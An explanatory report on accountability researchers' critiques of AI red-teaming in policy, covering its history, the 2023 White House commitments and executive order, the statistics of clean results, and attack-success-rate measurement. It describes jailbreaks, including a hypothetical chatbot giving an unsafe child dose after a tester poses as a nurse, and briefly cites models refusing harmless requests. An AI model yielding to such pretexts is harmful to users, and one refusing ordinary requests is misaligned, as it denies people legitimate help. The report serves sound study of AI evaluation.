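# Accountability researchers' critiques of AI red-teaming as a substitute for regulation

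## What red-teaming is and how it entered AI policy

Red-teaming is testing in which people act as adversaries and try to make a plan, an organisation or a machine fail. Military planners developed it during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later adopted it. AI companies now use the word differently, to mean writing prompts that provoke a model into producing text or images its makers do not want. In 2023 the practice moved from company laboratories into government policy. The White House backed a public test of chatbots, seven companies promised to red-team their most powerful models, and President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report red-team results to the federal government. Researchers who study how to hold AI companies accountable objected that officials and companies were relying too heavily on these tests.

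### From war games to computer security

The term "red-teaming" dates from the 1960s, when American strategists were designing war games in which neither side had full information about the other and somebody had to play the Soviet Union. According to an interview in The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, "red" referred to the Soviet Red Army, and the method grew out of game theory, the security studies of Harvard and RAND, and Robert McNamara's Pentagon. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that the blue team stood for the United States. The idea is much older. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) repeats a comparison by Micah Zenko, author of a widely cited book on red teams, to the "Devil's Advocate" whom the Catholic church once appointed to argue against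 candidates for sainthood.

In *Red Team*, a conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations published, Zenko explains why militaries use a separate team. Officers at a headquarters spend 16 to 20 hours a day together pursuing one objective, and anyone who raises doubts is challenging everyone else in the room. Few people can do that for long, so commanders give the job to a separate group.

Reviewers of Zenko's book *Red Team* identified two conditions that are relevant to the later argument about AI. Begley (2016) took the central theme to be that "you cannot grade your own homework". The NDU Press reviewer (2017) stressed that the boss must want the answer, since a red team does no good if the boss uses it as cover for a decision already made.

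Computer security acquired red teams as the hackers of the 1980s and 1990s turned professional. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on the need for stronger security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sign that hackers had become respectable. Companies went on to hire many hackers to attack the companies' own systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems, as paraphrased in WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026).

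Security people distinguish red-teaming from a penetration test, in which experts probe a network for exploitable weaknesses. A red team also looks at staff and procedures, e.g. whether an employee will hold the door for a stranger carrying a large box. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job was to tell the client it needed a risk assessment, "not to attack models".

### What the word means for generative AI

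According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since its 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, a generative AI system that creates images from plain-language requests, or prompts. OpenAI describes their work in system cards, which developers publish with a model to explain its tests, limits and safeguards.

Most AI red-teaming consists of prompting. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and the red-teamer looks for wording that gets round the refusal (a "jailbreak"). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that the term had lost much of its meaning from security. A red team that only writes prompts will not discover weaknesses that let someone steal a model's files or plant corrupt examples in its training data. Google and NVIDIA included such attacks in their own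 accounts of red-teaming, so the term already covered different work at different companies.

Singh and colleagues found that most experiments with generative AI follow four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the faults and test later models.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The organisers of a red-teaming exercise recruit twelve testers: three pharmacists, a nurse, two security engineers and six customers. They give the testers one afternoon with the chat window that any customer would see, although developers sometimes let testers use a version without the safety filters instead.

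A tester asks a chatbot how many adult painkillers a small child can take. The chatbot refuses and recommends a doctor. The tester asks again, claiming to be a nurse on a night shift, and the chatbot gives a number that is too high. Singh and colleagues call this "interactive prompting" because the tester adjusts from one prompt to the next. It is the most common form of red-teaming, and both people and programs can do it. Reviewers then read the transcripts, decide which answers count as failures and pass them to the engineers, who may retrain the model or add a filter. The engineers keep the prompts that produced failures and try them on the next version.

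Much of what the test finds depends on decisions that the transcripts wouldn't show. If none of the twelve speaks Spanish, the company learns nothing about how the chatbot handles Spanish. Security specialists record these decisions in a threat model, a statement of which failures a test looks for, who might cause them, and with what resources. In the pharmacy's case, someone would have to decide whether the danger is a malicious user, a confused parent, or both.

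### How red-teaming became policy

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that seven developers had agreed to let thousands of people test their models that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Officials called this a "public evaluation", but the organisers' name for it, Generative AI Red Team, was the one that remained in use.

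Voluntary promises followed on 21 July. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them, as ANSI, the American standards institute, reported in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The first item in the text, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was "internal and external red-teaming". Companies were to give significant attention to:

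- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems;
- models' capacity to copy themselves;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of adversarial tests. The promises applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

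Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, legally defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Testers often work in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the system's developers. Most often, they are dedicated teams that use adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

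This definition is broader than the one used in computer security because adversarial methods are usual but not required, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed in *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*. Read literally, it would cover a structured test with no adversary.

President Biden gave two main instructions on red-teaming. He gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests, and he told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health) to report how those models performed in red-team tests. Until a better threshold was set, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

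Until NIST issued its guidance, companies were to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. That interim list does not include discriminatory outputs, which the Federal Register text gives as an example of what red teams look for.

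EU governments took a similar approach in May 2024 when they adopted the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose their adversarial testing.

President Trump rescinded the American order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 he signed another that asks companies, on a voluntary basis, to let the government examine certain advanced models before wider release, with a focus on cyber capabilities.

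### Accountability, assurance and audit

Much of the dispute depends on the differences between red-teaming, assurance, audit and accountability, terms that people in AI policy often use loosely. A restaurant illustrates the differences. The owner is red-teaming when they ask a friend to come in on a busy night and try to get a plate of undercooked chicken out of the kitchen. If the owner then shows an insurer the friend's report and the fridge's temperature log, they are offering assurance, which is evidence meant to give confidence that the kitchen meets a stated requirement. A hygiene inspector conducts an audit by checking the kitchen against the official code and concluding that it passes or fails. Accountability requires somebody with power over the owner, such as a city that can make the owner explain a failed inspection, judge the explanation, and close the restaurant.

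In the same restaurant, the owner's cook would be a first-party tester, a consultant on the owner's payroll a second-party one, and a newspaper critic who turns up unannounced a third-party one.

Jiahao Chen, whom Singh and colleagues cite, titled an October 2023 essay on AI "Red Teaming Is about Assurance, Not Accountability". Security specialists had drawn a similar distinction long before. Feffer and colleagues quote two of them, Wood and Duggan, who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit" because people who mistake it for one may share less information about possible vulnerabilities.

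### The critics and their objections

This report uses "accountability researchers" as a convenient label for these critics, who formed no single group. The earliest sustained statement of their criticisms was *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, an October 2023 policy brief from Data & Society, a research institute in New York. It was written by Friedler, Singh, Blili-Hamelin, Metcalf and Brian Chen (not the essayist). Blili-Hamelin belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped host the DEF CON event.

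In January 2024, Feffer, Zachary Lipton, Hoda Heidari and others at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed the research literature and six public cases. They asked in their subtitle whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a visible safety measure that reassures people without reducing the risk much. A month later, in *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) warned that the practice could become a rubber stamp for industry's products. Fazelpour teaches philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, Hadfield-Menell runs an AI alignment research group at MIT, and Belli founded a consultancy. Fazelpour and Belli had both been fellows at NIST, the agency that was to write the guidelines.

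Gillespie and colleagues, including Mary Gray, work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft red-teams its own products, but the researchers drew on no internal information. They compared red-teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media, when platforms made judgements about harm in private and the public heard little about the workers who applied them.

The wider debate about oversight also includes Inioluwa Deborah Raji and the AI Now Institute. Raji is a computer scientist known for work on auditing AI from outside the companies that build it. Friedler and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Raji and others on how to design a system of third-party audits. The AI Now Institute, also in New York, studies the concentration of power in the technology industry and favours binding rules over voluntary measures.

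Most of the critics wanted to keep red-teaming but limit its role. Friedler and colleagues recommended it alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. Fazelpour and colleagues called the government's interest in it promising, and Feffer and colleagues thought companies might well use it effectively in private. Singh and colleagues wanted more of it, in a form that let the public help decide what counts as harm.

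Together, the critics raised four objections. Red-teaming was ill-defined, so a company could say it had red-teamed a model without saying what it had done. Developers controlled it, choosing the testers and targets and deciding what to publish. It was narrow, because prompting a model reveals little about sociotechnical harm, which depends on how people and institutions use a system as well as on its outputs. And it might substitute for stronger measures, namely liability, transparency, and structural regulation (binding rules on what companies may build, deploy or control).

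## What a red-team test can and cannot prove

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share, and a panel of specialists studied how to build them. Groups known as tiger teams had already broken into commercial systems. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's view that these teams were of questionable value as a test of security. The results depended heavily on the team members' skill. Engineers could correct the flaws a team found, but they could not know whether it had found them all. Anderson noted that no known tiger team had yet failed to break in, but if one did, people could conclude only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

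The same asymmetry applies to chatbots. If one tester gets the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the transcript proves that the chatbot can do so. But when twelve testers spend an afternoon trying and get nothing, they learn only that those prompts did not work that day. CSET (2025), summarising a workshop with academics, officials and companies, made the same point and added that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, people often take this as an assurance that the model will be safe.

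Testers can't try everything. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, borrow an argument that Symons and Horner made about ordinary software. Even a simple program can have too many paths for anyone to run them all, so any claim about its overall reliability is a prediction from a sample. A chatbot that accepts any sentence in any language is at least as hard to test fully.

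### How much a clean result rules out

A clean result can put an upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate if the test meets some strict conditions. Suppose the pharmacy chain draws 3,000 conversations at random from those its customers will really have, and the chatbot gives no dangerous answer in any of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

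A popular chatbot could have 10 million similar conversations, and a failure rate at the 0.1% upper limit would then produce 10,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the company can't learn that from the test. To lower the upper limit to one failure in a million, it would need about three million test conversations without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", for side effects that nobody observed in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, also tells readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, because a trial that never tested patients' livers will report no liver damage.

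This calculation assumes random, independent attempts, which red-teaming deliberately avoids. Testers pick prompts that look likely to work and adjust the next one when one fails, so the 0.1% doesn't apply to any wider set of conversations. A high failure rate under skilled attack may greatly overstate how often ordinary customers will encounter failures, and a test that finds none may understate it.

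Unless red-team prompts are harder than customers' prompts in every way that matters, a chatbot that passes the test may still fail with customers. A security engineer may try elaborate role-play but never think to write like a tired parent who measures medicine in kitchen spoons and gets the child's weight wrong.

Red-team tests also use far fewer prompts than a model receives in real use, though researchers have made some progress on this problem. A chatbot's answers vary, so the same prompt may produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each prompt in a small test. They then measured how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added prompts, and extended the curve. When they used 900 prompts to forecast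 the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's refusals. It is therefore useful mainly to developers who have a representative sample of real use, rather than only prompts written by a dozen testers.

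### Who chooses the targets, the team and the meaning of success

If the testers' choices determine what a result means, it matters who makes them. Fazelpour and colleagues built their February 2024 essay on this point, asking who sets the targets of a red-team exercise, who is on the team and who decides what counts as success.

The researchers observed that a system may look free of discrimination because nobody told the red team to look for it. Detailed instructions carry a different risk. Testers who work through a list of known dangers may miss the unexpected ones, and finding those is one of the main reasons to have a red team. To illustrate how a team's membership affects what it finds, the researchers imagined a healthcare chatbot. Engineers from a competitor, university researchers and advocates for patients with poor access to care would each probably find different faults in it.

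A successful attack is easy to recognise when a chatbot reveals somebody's social security number. Success is harder to judge when the chatbot writes a recipe for a biological weapon, because someone has to establish whether the recipe would work. People may also disagree about how toxic a remark is, or about how long an attacker should keep trying before the team records the attack as a failure.

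A company that runs its own exercise can answer these questions to suit itself and then announce that it has red-teamed its model. Fazelpour and colleagues concluded that such vague evaluations give companies "a superficial way to self-certify their products". Ranjit Singh, one of the Data & Society researchers, made the same complaint in Siegel Family Endowment's interview *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*. If a law required red-teaming, Singh said, companies could "simply say that they did" it. Singh hoped that NIST's guidelines would specify what red-teaming must involve.

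The argument shows what a company could get away with, but not how many companies tried. As a remedy, Fazelpour and colleagues wanted organisers to publish the reasons for their choices, the public to have a say in at least some of them, and an independent body to oversee the process.

Newer evidence suggests that instructions alone can alter the outcome of a red-team test. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen respects, including length, examples and definitions of harm. In a controlled experiment, they then rewrote instructions from five real exercises for different harms at different levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker. They ran the 100 attacks it produced from each version against five models,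 for 22,500 attacks in all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The researchers concluded that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The attackers were programs, so the effects may differ in size for human attackers. A high success rate also doesn't show that a team searched widely, because a team that pursues one named poison may succeed often and discover nothing else.

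### When testers can agree on a failure

Friedler and colleagues had turned similar worries into practical advice in October 2023. Their policy brief lists conditions under which red-teaming works and conditions under which it doesn't, followed by four recommendations. They line up roughly like this:

| Red-teaming works when | It does not work when | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| people agree on what would count as a flaw | the outcome is complex or contested | say openly what the exercise can and cannot assess |
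| outsiders have access to the system and learn what the testers found | the process and the system are closed to outsiders | give outsiders transparent access |
| it forms part of a broader assessment | the organisers want a seal of approval | combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation |
| the organisation has committed plans and resources to deal with the results | nobody has the means or the authority to act | arrange staff, procedures and money for repairs before the test |

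Much of this is management advice that few red-teamers would dispute. The condition that limits red-teaming most is that people must agree on what counts as a flaw. The brief gives fairness as an example of an outcome that doesn't meet this condition.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and 100 people apply from each of two towns. In one town 60 applicants would repay, and in the other 40 would. A model that approves exactly those who would repay makes no mistakes, yet it approves 60% of applicants from one town and 40% from the other. A tester may report this gap as discrimination, while the bank cites it as proof of accuracy. Both accept the numbers, so more prompting will not settle their disagreement about what fairness requires.

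Unfairness is also difficult to test for because it is often a pattern across many decisions. A single transcript can expose a leaked credit card number, but it usually can't show that a model treats one group worse than another, since that requires comparing it with what the model tells other people.

The objection Friedler and colleagues raise in the brief concerns testing for fairness "without a precise and broadly agreed upon definition". But a team that settles on a definition can test for fairness, e.g. by submitting the same job application under different names and counting the interviews offered. The team is then running a controlled experiment, and the adversarial part of red-teaming contributes little.

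Three of the brief's five authors had made a broader argument that August. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, compared red-teaming with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of five principles that the White House had issued in 2022. They thought that red-teaming served only the principle that systems should be safe and effective. As a technical exercise it could not satisfy the other four:

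- protection from algorithmic discrimination;
- data privacy;
- notice and explanation;
- human alternatives to automated systems.

This is a little too strict if it means that red-teaming can't help with those subjects at all. A tester can extract private data or provoke a bigoted remark, and the organisers at DEF CON sorted their challenges under the Blueprint's principles. But the essay is right that finding a violation is different from securing a right. Prompting a model won't give a rejected loan applicant an explanation or a person to appeal to. The essay says that "red-teaming is not a plan" because it looks for flaws in plans that already exist. If no law specifies what a lender must explain, a red team has no legal duty to test the lender's chatbot against.

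### Comparing attack success rates

Developers and researchers increasingly report red-teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person but is often another AI model. In *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argued that people generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems, though having a single number makes it easy to compare two companies' models, or this year's model with last year's.

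The sequel, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), sets two conditions for a sound comparison, "conceptual coherence" and "measurement validity". Its authors all work for Microsoft, so this criticism comes from inside a large developer.

Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate things worth comparing. Comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one wouldn't show which drug works better. The paper found a similar comparison in a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established attack on 31%. They generated 392 responses to each request with the new attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one response to each request with the established attack. A request with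 a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique added, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. They sent each request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. A company could therefore raise or lower its own success rate considerably by changing how many tries it allows.

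A success rate has measurement validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and poorly chosen prompts can undermine that. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Ten other requests in the set were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. A high success rate on these requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

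The mix of prompts can even reverse a ranking. Take two imaginary models and two exercises of 100 prompts each, one mostly about medicine and the other mostly about fraud:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on medical prompts | 10% | 20% |
| Failure rate on fraud prompts | 40% | 20% |
| Failures with 80 medical and 20 fraud prompts | 16 | 20 |
| Failures with 20 medical and 80 fraud prompts | 34 | 20 |

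Model A looks safer in the medical exercise and much worse in the fraud exercise, although neither model has changed. A company could deliberately choose the mix that makes its model look good if it knew the model's weak spot, or arrive at that mix by accident if it didn't.

The choice of judge can also reverse which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT, used as the judge, put it at 64% and 36%.

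This can happen because a judge makes different mistakes about different models. The expected rate is

reported rate = (*c* × *t*) + (*f* × (1 − *t*)),

where *t* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks really succeed half the time on both of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it catches 90% of the successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless responses, the reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, the reported rate is 46%. A reader would see a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models.

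Two papers from 2026 suggest that errors of this size are realistic. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested one AI judge with twelve differently worded sets of instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses moved by as much as 24.2 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared AI judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 6,442 responses. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. Overestimating makes a model look worse than it is, so bad measurement does not always favor the company.

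A regulator who learns that a model's attack success rate has fallen from 20% to 10% can't yet conclude that the model has improved. The regulator would also need to know which prompts the testers used, how many tries they allowed, and how often the judge was wrong about each version. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring and report the judge's errors separately for each model. CSET suggests testing a model with and without its safety features to see what those features do. Such comparisons are possible, but they require stricter methods than an open-ended search for failures does.

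### A criterion for security theater

Feffer and colleagues made a narrower charge of security theater than their subtitle suggests. They wrote that gestures towards red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verge on security theater", not that red-teaming itself does. Applying the charge to a particular exercise requires a way to tell theater from a real precaution.

A reasonable way to judge a red-team exercise is to ask whether any result could have changed a decision. Suppose a pharmacy chain has advertised that its chatbot will launch on Monday, and the testers meet the Friday before. If the managers would launch whatever the testers found, and then told customers that experts had tested the chatbot, the exercise was only for show. It was a real test if they had agreed to postpone the launch over a single dangerous dose, even if the testers found nothing and the launch went ahead.

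The criterion fits the purposes people in the field give for red-teaming. *Reality Check* (2025) lists informing "go/no-go decisions" about deployment as one purpose, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to organisations' process for approving projects. Timing matters for the same reason. Some practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that red-teaming came just before public release, when changes are expensive.

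Judging a red-team exercise by whether it could change a decision requires specifying which decision. Red teams nearly always find something, and engineers can nearly always block the exact prompt that worked, so almost every exercise would pass if a small patch counted. The decision should be the one the company is reassuring people about, usually whether the system is fit to release. Outsiders also can't observe what managers would have done with a worse result. They could judge better if companies wrote down beforehand which findings would stop a release and published the list.

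A test can meet the criterion and still be a poor one. For example, the pharmacy's managers might be willing to cancel the launch if the chatbot gave a wrong dose, but never have tested it in Spanish.

Spelda and Stritecky, who study security at Charles University in Prague, make the broader argument that neither training nor testing can supply the guarantees of AI safety that governments want. In their view, companies fill the gap with "speech acts", statements that do something by being made, as a promise does. When companies announce red-teaming and research programmes, they present themselves as prepared and ease the public's worries. Spelda and Stritecky take this idea from Didier Bigo's work on how officials become able to make claims about threats such as terrorism and migration. They argue that the companies' practices changed the public image of AI safety and prepared the way for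 President Biden's 2023 order, which accepted training and red-teaming as "sufficient for AI safety".

This argument is sound about the gap, which follows from the asymmetry Anderson described, but much weaker about the order. The order defined red-teaming as an effort to find flaws, which does not guarantee safety. Fazelpour and colleagues, who had criticisms of their own, read the order as combining several ways of reducing risk. Spelda and Stritecky themselves raise the possibility that red-teaming's place in the order came from a successful partnership between government and industry. They support the reading they prefer with companies' announcements and a theory of how such announcements work, but offer no evidence from the people who drafted the order.

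Their reading also doesn't settle whether a particular test was useful. Announcing a test can reassure the public even when the test also leads the company to delay a release. The paper's most practical suggestion may be that companies build more small models for single tasks, such as matching candidates to jobs. Testers could check more of what such a model does, and the regulator for that field could oversee it.

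### Searching without measuring

Red-teamers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they never set out to measure anything, and that finding an example of bad behaviour doesn't require a random sample. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the point and exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it aims to produce examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought of. Singh made the same distinction to the Siegel Family Endowment, saying that red-teaming was good at identifying problematic responses and could help to measure how often they occur if people did it consistently over time and across testers.

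Microsoft's red team defends its work on similar grounds. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how the team goes beyond standard safety benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole products, including the software around the model. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so it can't reveal a failure that its designers did not foresee, but a curious person trying out the product sometimes finds one. The asymmetry works in the red team's favour here, since one reproducible failure is enough to justify a repair, whatever the failure rate.

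The defence applies to an engineer who wants to know what to fix, but it doesn't support a company's claim to customers that its new model is safer than the old one, because that claim is about how often things go wrong. Some developers divide the work accordingly. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests. Once the pharmacy's tester has got past a refusal by posing as a nurse, engineers can write several thousand variations on the trick and count how many succeed before and after the repair. The count may show that the repair works against that trick, but it doesn't cover other tricks that testers have yet to find.

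## What published red-team exercises tested and disclosed

Outsiders have to rely mostly on what an AI company publishes to learn how it red-teams its models. In a 2024 survey of this public record, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-team exercises, classified 104 research papers, and read the public comments NIST had requested on how to carry out its part of President Biden's order.

They asked the same questions about each exercise: what the organisers meant by red-teaming, which model the testers attacked, which risks they looked for, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the organisers published and fixed afterwards.

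### Six public exercises

The researchers found six exercises by searching for reports and news stories. Five were company tests: Microsoft's of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, and Anthropic's of Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

Organisers used the term "red-teaming" for quite different activities. Some ran a single round of tests, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for national security risks, but broad searches for "harmful" behaviour were more common. Some of Microsoft's early work was closer to open-ended experimentation, meant to show what the model could do.

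The testers' time and access also varied widely:

| Testers | Access to the model | Time and resources | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and visitors to an event | Through an API, the connection that outside software uses | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | They concentrated on harms that were quick to provoke |
| Hand-picked experts | Usually an API, sometimes a version without safety guardrails | Few limits on time or computing power | They explored their chosen risks in more detail |
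| Other language models | Usually full access to the model's parameters | Limited by computing power and the number of prompts | They found only the kinds of offensive reply that an automatic judge could recognise |

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported six to seven months of red-teaming before a release. A crowd worker with 40 minutes has good reason to repeat whatever worked last time, and in one of Anthropic's exercises some testers kept attacking the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Risks that take longer to expose may have gone untested. None of the organisers gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time.

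The organisers published examples of the harmful output in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from its Claude 1 exercise so that others could use them to test their own models. OpenAI and DeepMind published examples but not the full set. After the national security exercise, Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive and began piloting a process for sharing them privately.

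Companies have good reason to keep a working attack secret, since somebody might use it. Feffer and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that companies could safely publish other things, such as the risks their testers had knowingly left out. The cost of an exercise is also fairly safe to publish, and outsiders could use it to judge whether they could afford to run one. Organisers usually disclosed the hourly pay of crowd workers, but none disclosed the full cost of the exercise.

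The organisers disclosed even less about repairs. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but when the model was already public, the organisers often did not report how they had dealt with that behaviour. They also had no common standard for reporting whether a repair had worked. Readers could therefore learn that testers had provoked a dangerous answer, but not whether the model would still give it.

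None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. This is limited evidence of security theater. A company that abandons a model has little reason to publish a report about it, so a search of public documents would seldom find such a case. Test results may also have led companies to delay a release or add safeguards first. Feffer and colleagues suggested that releases go unblocked because employees may never recommend blocking their employer's product, and outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. That is plausible, but these six cases can't confirm it.

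The survey also contains substantial evidence in favour of red-teaming. Developers had already evaluated all of these models with other methods, such as automatic toxicity scores, human ratings and question-and-answer benchmarks, but in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This supports the defence Microsoft's red team gave of its own work.

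Six exercises are enough to show that practices varied, but too few to show how common any one practice was. The researchers acknowledged that companies might be doing more in private than they disclosed.

### Harms people agree on and harms they dispute

For the second part of the survey, Feffer and colleagues collected papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and sorted them by the kind of risk tested. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or severity, and "consentive" if people agree on both, so that a properly working model should never produce the content in any context.

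| Kind of risk | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | Hate speech, bloody or sexual images, bomb-making instructions | 69 |
| Consentive | Leaked private information or training data, insecure code, material for phishing | 19 |
| Both | Hate speech and leaked personal details in the same study | 14 |
| Neither | Methods that leave the definition of harm to be worked out during the test | 2 |

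Two-thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, meaning outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. The researchers concluded that people had spent "undue effort" on these at the expense of outputs that are never acceptable. They also thought this focus had made models too cautious, citing work by Röttger and colleagues on models that refuse harmless requests, such as a question about where to buy a can of Coke.

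The counts don't show that the effort was undue. They measure papers rather than hours or money, and a disputed harm can be worse than an agreed one. Bomb-making instructions could kill people, while a leaked phone number usually won't. Researchers may also choose examples for reasons other than how much the harm worries them. Feffer and colleagues note that, although related information is on Wikipedia, researchers routinely ask models how to build a bomb because developers say their models should refuse. An answer proves that the safeguard failed, whether or not it is dangerous.

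The line between the two categories is also hard to draw. The researchers treat phishing material as unacceptable in any situation, but a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs realistic examples. They acknowledge that the categories simplify a spectrum.

The papers varied in their methods as well as their targets. In 20 papers, people wrote and judged the prompts by hand. In 42, AI models helped with one or both tasks. Another 14 used programs that kept altering a prompt until it worked, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could corrupt the model's training data.

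This variety is good evidence for the objection that red-teaming was ill-defined. It probably overstates the confusion somewhat, because Feffer and colleagues included jailbreaking papers whose techniques they considered "similar in spirit" to red-teaming, whether or not the papers used that term.

Developers' public responses to these papers were muted. Some researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about the weaknesses they had found, and most of the weaknesses persisted. One exception was an attack, demonstrated by Nasr and colleagues, that could make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in the terms of use, but only after the paper came out, which was 90 days after the researchers reported the problem.

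### Did contested harms get too much attention or too little?

Feffer and colleagues complained that red-teaming focused too much on dissentive risks, or harms whose definition people dispute. This puts them at odds with other critics. Discrimination is a standard example of such a harm, yet Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf had argued that red-teaming left it largely unaddressed, and the interim reporting rules in President Biden's order left out discriminatory outputs.

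Separating offensive wording from unequal treatment resolves much of the conflict. A tester who gets the pharmacy's chatbot to tell a racist joke has found a dissentive harm. So has a tester who shows that the chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish than in English, if people disagree about how much worse is acceptable. Feffer and colleagues put both in one category, along with nudity and bombs, so the total of 69 papers doesn't show how many studied each problem. Dozens could be about offensive jokes and almost none about unequal advice.

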